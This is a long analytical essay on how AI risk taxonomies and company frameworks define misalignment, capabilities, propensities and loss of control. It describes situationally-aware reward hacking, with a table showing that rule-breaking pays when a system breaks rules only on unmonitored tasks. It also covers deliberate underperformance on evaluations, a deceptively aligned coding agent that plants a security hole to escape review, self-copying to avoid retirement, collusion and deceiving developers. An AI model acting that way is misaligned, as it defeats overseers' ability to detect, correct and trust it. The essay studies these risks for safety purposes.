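Most of these abilities would help anyone who wanted to gain influence or threaten security. Situational awareness is on the list mainly because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful skills, such as understanding text, even though these skills could contribute to the same harms. They expect the most dangerous cases to combine several abilities and point out that a user or a hired worker could supply one that the model lacks.

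"Model evaluation for extreme risks" treats dangerous capabilities separately from misalignment. It proposes one set of tests for whether a model is capable of extreme harm and another, called alignment evaluation, for whether it has the propensity to cause it. The alignment tests look for behaviour such as pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model, resisting shutdown, or colluding with other AI systems against people.

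One rule is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has capabilities that would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. They would then need very strong controls on who uses it and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended. Capabilities therefore determine how much evidence of alignment a developer needs, but are not themselves evidence of misalignment.

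Later taxonomies don't always preserve this distinction. The MIT Repository lists deception under both misaligned AI (7.1) and dangerous capabilities (7.2). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes power-seeking in a section called "Dangerous Capabilities", separate from the section on misalignment, but its abstract describes power-seeking as a tendency and places it under misalignment. It also defines deception as an ability to misrepresent information for some advantage and, in the next sentence, as something that occurs when a model's output doesn't match its internal representations. A model could have the ability without the mismatch ever occurring.

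### Measuring an ability before anyone misuses it

The most practical reason to include capabilities is that developers can measure them before a model misbehaves. A tester can ask a model for a convincing lie to test how well it can lie, but asking would spoil a test of whether it lies unprompted.

Good behaviour is also harder to establish because it has to hold across many situations. As Shevlane and colleagues note, a model may say that it doesn't object to being shut down, but this is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

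*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example of how much a questionnaire item can differ from the situation it describes. In the questionnaire, a model is told that its developer will retire its weights tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at the company might instead get the same news in a cheerful email about an upgrade, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out what the email means for it, and could do many things besides answer yes or no. Nobody has yet settled whether questionnaire answers predict how agents behave, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede, so a reassuring answer is still weak evidence of safety.

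Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model can fail one and still have the ability it tests for. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance, so earlier tests would have underestimated it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, states that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is usually a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A capability test can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability much more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks one.

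The tests can also create risks. Shevlane and colleagues warn that test questions and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help people misuse a model. They suggest that competing developers might share more of their alignment results and report a capability only when it passes a high threshold. Outsiders may therefore learn little from early measurements that are useful to the developer.

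### The same ability in different hands

A second argument is that a dangerous ability matters whoever directs it. A model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital computers could do so for a criminal or in pursuit of its own misaligned goal. Restricting access to the model, or its access to the internet, could reduce both risks, so a developer who finds the ability needn't work out which is more likely before acting.

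This is an excellent reason to include dangerous capabilities in a risk taxonomy, but a poor one for including them in the definition of misalignment. A model that attacks a hospital for a criminal is doing what its user wants. Its developer presumably wanted it to refuse, and Shevlane and colleagues do say that evaluators should test for resistance to malicious users when they assess alignment. But refusing is a propensity, and the model would be equally able to carry out the attack whether it refused or agreed.

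Capabilities may also become less useful for telling models apart. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more as models become able to carry out a wider range of dangerous actions. If every leading model can write a persuasive lie, that ability does little to distinguish them. General ability can't replace a test of propensity either, because *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety scores.

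### Misalignment that depends on an ability

The third argument concerns misaligned behaviour itself. Some forms of reward hacking are possible only for a system that understands its situation.

Ordinary reward hacking doesn't require a policy to know that people are watching it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, describes a policy trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing, so the people watching rewarded it. The policy could have learned this through trial and error alone.

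"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" defines situational awareness as the ability to identify which knowledge about the world is relevant to the system and its circumstances, and to use it to choose actions. Researchers can test for it through behaviour, and it doesn't require awareness in the philosophical sense. It comes in degrees, and a system with a high degree of it could predict which behaviour its supervisors are looking for, know what data and algorithms they probably used to train it, and know how people might use other copies of it. Such a system could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its reward only when it predicted that nobody would notice, which the paper calls "situationally-aware reward hacking".

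The invented figures used earlier for penalising violations show why this ability matters. A task earns 10 points, a detected violation loses 20, and breaking a safety rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%. Now suppose the monitor catches 60% of violations on half the tasks and none on the other half, for an average of 30%.

| What the system does | Average reward per task |
|---|---|
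| Always keeps the rule | 4 |
| Always breaks the rule | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Breaks the rule only on unmonitored tasks | (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5 |

If a system can tell monitored tasks from unmonitored ones, it gets the most reward by breaking the rule whenever the monitor is absent. Otherwise, it does best by keeping the rule. The reward, penalty and monitor are the same in both cases, so an investigator who looked only at the scoring would miss that this ability made the violations worthwhile.

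Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect that supervisors who penalise violations will have trouble telling whether a system has improved or only learned which violations go unnoticed.

The argument shows that a developer who wants to prevent this kind of misalignment needs to know about the ability, but not that the ability is part of the misalignment. A shop assistant who misleads customers only when the owner is out must know when the owner is out, but honest assistants know that too, so the knowledge isn't part of the dishonesty.

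It would also be hard to say how much situational awareness a definition should require. The paper cites an early precursor in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. They only had to respond to a cue to do this, which puts them very near the bottom of the spectrum of situational awareness.

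### Abilities that help as well as harm

Situational awareness also makes models more useful. A model that can accurately assess its own knowledge and limits can express the right amount of confidence in its answers and choose plans it can carry out. If situational awareness counted as misalignment, improving a model in these ways would make it more misaligned, even if it never did anything its developers or users disliked.

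Ji, Qiu and colleagues, in their survey *AI Alignment* (2023), deal with this by using three groups:

- **"Double edge components"** can make a system more useful but can also worsen misalignment. They are situational awareness, broad goals, objectives that the system has learned for itself, and access to more resources.
- **Misaligned behaviours** include power-seeking, untruthful output, and deceiving or manipulating people.
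- **Dangerous capabilities** are tasks a system could carry out that would help to bring about extreme risks. According to the survey, they "may not necessarily be misaligned in themselves".

The survey explains that situational awareness can help a model recognise what people intend, but also makes more advanced reward hacking and deception possible. It therefore recommends prioritising situational awareness when testing for hazardous capabilities. This seems better than either calling situational awareness misaligned or ignoring it.

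The groups are less consistent than their names suggest. Of the four double edge components, situational awareness is an ability, two concern goals, and access to resources is an affordance. A figure labelled "Dangerous Capabilities" includes committing ethical violations while avoiding shutdown, which is conduct rather than an ability, and the survey also lists ethical violations among misaligned behaviours. These inconsistencies don't undermine the principle that an ability can deserve attention because it might contribute to misalignment, even if the ability itself is not misaligned.

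### How the EU Code separates the sources of risk

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the research agenda, gives a reason to assess capabilities and propensities separately. Testing a capability shows what harm is possible, but judging how likely that harm is also requires knowing the system's propensity to use the capability.

The EU Code applies this idea in detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies following the Code must look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary, because the AI Act lets companies show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

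Appendix 1.3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists these sources under three headings: 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. Several subjects appear under more than one heading.

| Subject | Capability | Propensity | Affordance or other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Being able to manipulate, persuade or deceive | Tending to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive | None specific to deception |
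| Tools | Being able to use tools, including a computer | None specific to tools | Having access to tools |
| Oversight | Being able to evade oversight, or to know when it is under evaluation | Harmfully resisting changes to its goals | The level of human oversight |
| Power | Being able to plan and strategise over long periods | "Power-seeking" | Access to computing power or critical infrastructure |
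| Other AI systems | Being able to automate AI research | "Colluding" with other AI systems | Interactions with other AI systems |

The division works best for tools, since a model may know how to use a web browser without having one, or have one and use it badly. It also helps with oversight, because it separates a model's skill at evading a monitor from whether anyone has installed one. The remedy also differs by heading. A company can take away a tool in an afternoon, but changing a tendency usually means further training, and removing an ability may damage useful skills that depend on it.

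The Code lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as two separate propensities, so it fairly clearly excludes capabilities from the definition. But the appendix also has separate entries for power-seeking, collusion and the tendency to deceive, and it is unclear whether these are kinds of misalignment. A model that deceived its developer to gain more computing power might fit four of the ten entries. This overlap is harmless in a checklist of possible sources of risk, which is what the appendix is for, but it would matter more to someone using the entries to count incidents.

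A few entries also seem to be in the wrong list. "Lack of performance reliability" is among the propensities, although a model that often fails at a task may just be bad at it. One capability covers anything that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights, which defines the ability entirely by the harm.

### Whether deception fits the scheme

The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that produces false beliefs, and the appendix lists deception under both capabilities and propensities. The definition is consistent with both listings, because a model can be able to produce false beliefs systematically, tend to do so, or both.

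The rest of the glossary entry is harder to divide into abilities and tendencies. It includes the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Detecting the evaluation requires an ability, which the appendix lists under self-reasoning, and underperforming in response is a tendency. The example therefore combines two sources of risk that the appendix lists separately.

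This combination also makes the sources hard to measure separately. Suppose a model never passes a test without trying. Its score is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{tries})$$

A model that would pass 90% of the time if it tried, but tries on only half the questions, gets the same 45% score as a weaker model that always tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* calls having the ability "competence" and showing it successfully "performance". A test measures only performance, so inferring competence requires an assumption about the model's propensity to try. The methods that the Code requires for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as adjusting prompts and training the model further, must therefore also minimise the risk of models deceiving their testers.

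A weak tendency can also hide a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A tester might wrongly conclude that it can't persuade people.

Their formula for propensities, a rising curve multiplied by a falling one, helps to explain why. If the upper limit $b_u$ on the useful range goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities:

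$$\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)) \to 1 \quad \text{so} \quad P(\text{success}) \to \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))$$

If having more of a trait never lowers a model's score on a test, the trait behaves mathematically like a capability. Willingness to deceive is probably such a trait in a test that asks a model to fool someone. The score will therefore rise with both skill and willingness, and a tester can't tell from this test alone whether a high score reflects one or the other.

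The distinction between capabilities and propensities is still useful, because they are different properties even when a test fails to separate them. But a company can't assess capabilities first and leave propensities for later, because the capability results already depend on propensities.

The Code also gives capabilities more weight than propensities when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chapter whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires companies to set measurable "risk tiers" that are defined in terms of capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". So a company could list the tendency to deceive as a source of risk and test for it, yet leave it out of its tiers. The final decision must still take account of the test results, which reduces the imbalance. Giving capabilities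 more weight is reasonable because they are easier to measure, but it brings the Code closer in practice to a capability-based approach than its three lists suggest.

Elsewhere the Code treats capabilities and propensities more evenly. A company may do less testing for a model that is similar to one it has already judged safe. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in propensities that would materially increase the risk. The word "known" weakens the second condition, because a company won't know about differences it hasn't looked for.

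### What each approach would have a company test

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI sales assistants for the electronics shop. In a role-play test, the company tells each assistant to convince a tester that customers have no legal protection without a warranty. It also watches 1,000 ordinary sales conversations and counts how often each assistant tries the same lie without being told to. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that each assistant lies as well in ordinary conversations as in the test.

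| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success when told to lie | 80% | 10% |
| Unprompted attempts per 1,000 conversations | 1 | 200 |
| Customers misled per 1,000 in ordinary use | 0.8 | 20 |
| Customers misled per 1,000 if a dishonest owner orders it to lie to everyone | 800 | 100 |

A company that tested only capabilities would worry about A and approve B, even though B would mislead 25 times as many customers in ordinary use. If it tested only propensities, it would approve A and might not discover what a dishonest owner could do with it. A misleads few customers only because it seldom tries, so the company would also be unprepared if A's behaviour changed, for instance because a software update began rewarding it for each sale.

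A company following the Code would be expected to consider both rows of test results, as well as affordances such as whether anyone reads the transcripts and whether the assistant can see a customer's past purchases. The Code addresses far larger harms than unwanted warranties, but the same multiplication applies. Even with both tests, the company could underestimate the risk if the assistant recognised the 1,000 conversations as a trial and behaved better than usual.

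If a taxonomy puts "dangerous capabilities" and "misalignment" in the same entry, a company could record both A and B there, and a reader could not tell that A lies skilfully but rarely, while B lies clumsily but often. With separate entries, the company would record a dangerous capability for A and a misaligned propensity for B. This is a strong practical reason for keeping capabilities out of the definition of misalignment and giving them their own entry in the taxonomy.

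### Deceiving developers as a category of its own

*Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the deception of developers should be a distinct category of risk, which would remove this kind of deception from both lists. The paper defines it as behaviour that systematically leads developers to underestimate or mischaracterise a system's dangerous capabilities, propensities or behaviours.

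They argue that this kind of deception affects every other category. A developer will underestimate the risk of cyberattacks if a model hides its ability to assist them, and the risk of losing control if it hides a tendency to resist shutdown. Regulators and customers will often repeat the mistake because they depend heavily on what the developer tells them. The error may also carry over to later models, since companies now use AI systems to design and evaluate their successors. An assistant in the shop who falsified the sales records would be a special problem for the same reason, since the owner uses those records to find other problems.

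The category is useful because it does not depend on what a model intends. Duan and colleagues distinguish strategic deception, in which a system misleads people in pursuit of its goals, from patterns such as flattery that a system may learn through reward hacking without any such plan. They consider strategic deception more dangerous because a system with goals may adapt to avoid detection. But either kind can leave a developer with false beliefs about a model, so an investigator could assign an incident to the category without deciding whether the model had goals.

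The proposed definition is so broad that, read literally, it might include a model that openly refuses to answer questions about weapons during a capability test. If an automatic scorer marks each refusal as a wrong answer, the refusals will systematically lead the developer to underestimate the model's capabilities. The EU Code warns companies to look out for this problem, but few people would call an open refusal deception. Duan and colleagues' general definition of deception, which requires the behaviour to serve "outcomes other than truth-telling", doesn't clearly exclude such refusals either, since they serve to prevent harm.

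They also call the deception of developers "a particularly consequential subclass of reward hacking", which is odd because the category is supposed to be distinct. The description suits a model that has learned to flatter the people who grade it, but it fits less well with their example of subverting training, in which a model goes along with its training to protect its existing preferences from change. A high reward is at most a means to that end.

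Whether the proposal would improve a taxonomy depends largely on how many labels each case can have. The MIT Repository's coders put each risk under only one entry, so a new category would take cases away from the misaligned AI entry and make it look smaller. In a database that allows several labels, an investigator could record a hidden cyber capability as both a dangerous capability and a deception of the developer, without losing any information. Duan and colleagues' reasoning supports allowing several labels. If deceiving a developer makes the findings on other risks less trustworthy, readers need to see the warning next to those findings.

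## Misalignment defined by what the system knows and intends

An AI sales assistant that overcharges customers for warranties may be using an old price list, or it may have learned that higher prices earn it more reward. A new price list would fix the first problem, but an assistant pursuing reward might find another way to overcharge.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of misalignment on this kind of difference. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks into four areas according to the defences that would help.

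| Area | What happens | Example | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The AI helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure | Testing for dangerous capabilities, restricting access, protecting the weights from theft |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human checks | Better oversight during training, then monitoring and limited access |
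| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will do so | The AI overloads a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance | More capable AI, safety checks on its actions, gradual release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives or culture push everyone towards a bad outcome | New norms and institutions |

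Misalignment and misuse can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

### What "knowingly" requires

The definition is broader than the word "knowingly" suggests. In a footnote, the researchers explain that they chose the word for brevity and have a "very expansive notion" of knowledge in mind. Under their more precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system needn't be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to find it.

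An extrinsic reason, by contrast, lies in the outside world. The paper's examples show where this puts the boundary.

| Example | Would people normally say that the AI knew? | Area |
|---|---|---|
| A system persuades its overseers of an answer that it has worked out is false | Yes | Misalignment |
| A trading system, penalised in training only when it was caught insider trading, comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate | Probably not | Misalignment |
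| A loan system marks down applicants from a minority group | No | Misalignment |
| A chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't mentioned it | No | Mistake |

The definition therefore doesn't require the AI to intend harm, or even to be aware of it in the ordinary sense. Counting the training process as part of what a system "knows" stretches the word especially far, because the system itself may have no access to that information.

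However, the definition does require harm. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin and the model that used a chess engine to win a game harmed nobody, so it is unclear whether either qualifies.

### Where the training faults fit

The paper names goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming as two possible sources of misalignment. It uses "specification gaming" to cover both reward hacking and flawed training data. Defining misalignment by what a system knows is therefore compatible with defining it by cause, because the training faults explain how the system came to have reasons that its designers reject.

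Shah, Irpan and colleagues also point out that both sources are properties of the AI system. In principle, examining the model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on a particular input, whereas assessing misuse or mistakes requires looking at how people use it. The input matters because the models in Vaid's experiments behaved very differently after they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

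The researchers worry most about "deceptive alignment", which does involve knowledge and intention in the ordinary sense. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that differs from what people want, knows that it differs, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. Their example extends the earlier one, in which a programming system cares about getting its code accepted. The system takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once its developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less oversight. It then gets reviewers to accept code containing a security hole that lets it later release more code without any review.

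Three things have to come together for this to happen:

- Specification gaming rewards some form of bad behaviour, which the researchers consider very common and hard to avoid.
- The system becomes able to plan towards its goals while in use, which they consider very likely as capabilities improve.
- Goal misgeneralisation produces an undesirable long-term goal. They are least certain about this step, and put it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In April 2025, they knew of no case in which goal misgeneralisation had produced a long-term goal.

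### Why an adversary needs different defences

The best argument for defining misalignment by knowledge is that methods for catching errors can fail against a system that is trying to avoid detection. Suppose an AI bookkeeper gets 20 of a shop's 1,000 invoices wrong, and the owner checks 100 at random. The chance that every wrong invoice escapes is about

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

so the owner has roughly an 88% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose the bookkeeper falsifies 20 invoices on purpose and can tell which ones the owner will check. It can falsify only the others, and the owner's chance of finding one falls to zero. Checking the same 100 invoices more carefully won't help. The owner would need to keep the choice of invoices secret or restrict what the bookkeeper can change.

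Shah, Irpan and colleagues recommend much the same for misaligned AI. Their first line of defence is to train the model well, and their second is to prevent severe harm if the training fails. For the second, they borrow an approach from computer security, treating the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for someone else.

Training a system on the errors developers catch should make honest errors rarer, but it may only make deliberate misbehaviour harder to detect. The researchers therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's findings as a training signal.

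More capable AI should make fewer mistakes, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. But greater ability to plan is one of the three ingredients of deceptive alignment, so a developer who mistook misalignment for error might release a more capable model as the solution and make the misalignment worse.

These are strong reasons to distinguish adversaries from errors, but the paper's definition doesn't follow that distinction. The paper's diagram of the four areas gives "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment, yet the definition covers the biased loan system, which isn't hiding anything or adapting to its overseers. An auditor could find the bias with the kind of random check that catches an incompetent bookkeeper. If the category is meant to identify systems that need the defences used against spies, the loan system doesn't belong in it.

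The broad definition makes more sense as a guide to what overseers could find by looking inside a model. According to the paper, they could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and correctly endorsed that output. This approach, called informed oversight, could expose the loan system's bias as well as a secret plan. But it could not expose the faulty power line, because the system never had that information. The paper's boundary between misalignment and mistakes therefore depends on whether the relevant information was in the system.

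In practice, it may be hard to locate the information. CSIS gives the example of a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. The model must have come across the fact that a car wash needs a car, but failed to use it. A probe might find the fact inside the model without showing whether the advice came from a bad aim or a lapse in reasoning.

### Misalignment without intention

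Under a simpler definition, which leaves out knowledge, a system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its designers intended. "Goal" here can simply mean whatever aim is most useful for predicting what the system does across many situations.

By this definition, fairly simple systems are already misaligned. The boat that circled the lagoon is easiest to predict if we assume it aimed for points, while its designers wanted it to race. Early versions of ChatGPT may also be misaligned, because they often stated falsehoods with great confidence. Training had taught them to imitate human writing and please human raters, and neither is quite the same as aiming for the truth.

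Under this definition, some failures show a lack of ability rather than misalignment, as when a chess program tries to win but loses to mediocre players. Good behaviour also doesn't prove alignment. An employee may do what the boss wants only because the boss has leverage over them, and an AI system under tight control could behave well for a similar reason.

The chess program also shows why some of ChatGPT's errors are difficult to classify. ChatGPT once insisted that 47 is larger than 64. The error could have come from training that rewarded plausible answers over true ones, or the model may simply have been bad at comparing numbers. So even if a definition leaves out what the system knows, an investigator still has to work out what the system was trying to do.

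The main advantage of the simpler definition is that it lets researchers study misalignment before any system is sophisticated enough to scheme. Game-playing agents and chatbots are designed and trained very differently, yet both can end up with goals that nobody wanted, which suggests that misalignment isn't specific to one method. A definition that required a system to understand and defy its developers' wishes would exclude most of this evidence.

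CSIS goes further and defines misalignment as any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, including the advice about the car wash. It places cases on a scale, with ordinary errors at one end, while lasting goals that are incompatible with human safety or control would be at the other. Most of the recent cases that have worried researchers fall in between, where a model exploits a loophole or hides information because this serves some objective.

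Intention therefore still matters as a measure of how serious a case is. This seems better than counting only intentional cases, at least for people who keep records of incidents, because they can usually establish that a system did something unwanted, while evidence of deceptive intent is much harder to obtain. But a very broad category is of little use unless people also record how serious each case is, since a count of "misaligned behaviour" could otherwise consist largely of minor cases such as bad travel advice.

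### Whose intentions count

Shah, Irpan and colleagues judge a system only against its developer's intent. CSIS also considers the user's intent, and the MIT Repository's definition adds ethical standards. When these criteria conflict, the same behaviour can count as misaligned under one definition but not another.

Suppose an electronics shop uses an AI company's model as its sales assistant. A customer asks it for a fake receipt so that a broken laptop bought elsewhere seems covered by the shop's warranty. The AI company forbids its models to forge documents.

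OpenAI has published one way of ordering such claims. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how it wants its models to behave. The spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, and a model should normally treat a person's instructions as the best guide to what that person values. This applies only within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and the model must also respect other values, including honesty. The table applies this ordering to the fake receipt, assuming that the limits rule out forgery.

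| What the assistant does | Developer's intent only (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) | Developers' or users' intent (CSIS) | Ordered intentions (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly refuses | Aligned | Diverges from what the user intended | Behaves as it should |
| Writes a convincing receipt | Misuse, and also misalignment if it knows that this causes harm | Diverges from what the developer intended | Breaks a firm limit |
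| Writes a receipt with a deliberate flaw and tells the customer that it will work | Misaligned only if misleading the customer does harm that the developer didn't intend | Diverges from what the user intended, and perhaps the developer too | Conflicts with honesty |

The assistant cannot meet the CSIS definition of alignment, if read literally, because the developer and the customer want incompatible things. Ranking the two solves this by establishing whose wishes take priority. It also explains why a model isn't misaligned just because its refusal disappoints the user.

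If the assistant writes a convincing receipt, the incident fits two of the DeepMind areas, because the customer is causing harm against the developer's intent and the assistant is knowingly doing the same. The researchers allow for such overlaps and suggest using the defences from both areas. A database that accepts only one label per incident would need a rule for choosing between the two areas.

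Giving priority to users would also have a drawback, because a model that does whatever its user wants is more useful to criminals as well as to everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AGI would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because people could direct it to do terrible things. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although in principle alignment needn't do so.

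The DeepMind definition gives priority to developers, which leaves the public exposed when a developer's intentions are bad. Suppose an AI company orders its own model to manipulate an election, and the model obeys. None of DeepMind's four risk areas covers this case. It isn't misalignment, because the model does what its developer wants, or misuse, which has to go against the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, because the model knows what it is doing, or a structural risk, because changing one company's behaviour would prevent it. The researchers acknowledge that the four areas don't cover every risk, but this is a large omission.

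One reply is that getting AI to do what its designers want is a technical problem, whereas deciding whose wishes it should follow is an ethical and political one. Solving the technical problem would at least let people choose which values to build in. This is a fair reason for researchers to focus on the developer's intent, but a poor one for regulators, who may need to protect the public from the developer.

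### Where the companies' safety frameworks put misalignment

Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe the severe risks they track and how they will respond to them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all address misalignment, but in different places.

| Company | Misalignment | Manipulation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shares a category with AI research and development | A form of misuse | Mainly the automation of AI research |
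| OpenAI | One possible source of loss of control | A separate category, still exploratory | One measure of the risk of loss of control |
| Anthropic | One of the risks from autonomy | Left out of the May 2025 policy | The broader heading that includes misalignment |

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) starts from capabilities. Regular assessments of misalignment risk begin when a model has enough stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The company can then accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. The framework cites the 2025 paper for examples of safeguards but doesn't use its test of what the AI knows, which is understandable because capabilities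 are easier to test than an AI's reasons for acting.

The categories have changed quite a lot since early 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 and treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory risk. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still assesses a model under version 3.1.

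OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not misalignment. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the April 2025 version, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) as areas for further research. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, and said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another forum post, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category.

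OpenAI wrote its other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its four categories are cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation is probably included because the EU Code requires companies to assess it. But OpenAI hasn't set any risk tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive, not on whether it intends to deceive.

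According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again in August because its models were reaching the most serious thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model's cybersecurity capabilities as critical.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy prioritised weapons and AI that carries out AI research by itself. The Future of Life Institute noted in a comparison of company frameworks that Anthropic left out persuasion because it didn't think the risk was well enough understood. By August 2026, Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, discusses "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a risk from autonomy. The report distinguishes misalignment that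 the company has found from misalignment that it may have missed, and misalignment that pervades a model from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. These distinctions concern Anthropic's knowledge of the model, whereas the 2025 DeepMind paper is concerned with the model's own knowledge.

How a framework classifies manipulation could matter in the electronics shop. Suppose the AI sales assistant starts to manipulate customers there and in thousands of other shops, although neither the shops nor the developer asked it to. OpenAI's category covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which could include an AI system acting on its own, although most of the category's examples involve people using AI. Google DeepMind's category covers only people misusing a model's ability to manipulate, so the assistant would have to come under misalignment. The threshold there concerns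 undermining human control, and an assistant could mislead a great many customers without resisting its developer.

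## Misalignment defined by loss of human control

People who define the problem by loss of control think a risk taxonomy should name that outcome, in which humans can no longer direct, modify or stop a system. They treat misalignment as one of several possible causes. By this definition, a developer who can still switch off an AI sales assistant hasn't lost control of it, no matter how many customers it misleads.

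### Judging control without knowing the motive

Suppose the shop's AI assistant also orders stock, and the owner discovers that it has ordered 400 televisions. The owner can tell it to cancel the order, change its settings or switch it off. The owner remains in control unless all of these fail, and can check this without knowing whether the assistant was pursuing reward, had misread an instruction or was obeying a thief.

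A definition based on loss of control is easier to apply than one based on training or knowledge. Investigators may not have a model's training history, and a probe may not reveal why it acted, but they can check whether it stopped when someone told it to. Similarly, a company can list factors outside the model, such as its permissions, even if it doesn't know the model's goals. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on these outside factors. According to Uuk and colleagues, it does so because researchers don't yet understand well how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control.

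Defining the risk by its outcome, loss of control, also covers cases that an entry for misalignment might miss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, for example out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. Conversely, a misaligned system could remain under control if the safety measures were good enough, although Uuk and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for highly capable systems.

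Defining misalignment by loss of control has a drawback, because the owner finds out whether the off switch works by pressing it. That is fine for a shop's system, but far too late for one that has already copied itself to data centres around the world. People who define the risk by its outcome therefore also need a list of warning signs.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift in a model's behaviour. The method comes from US intelligence agencies, which used it in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. An "indicator" is something to watch for, and an "indication" is evidence that it is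 happening. Six warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

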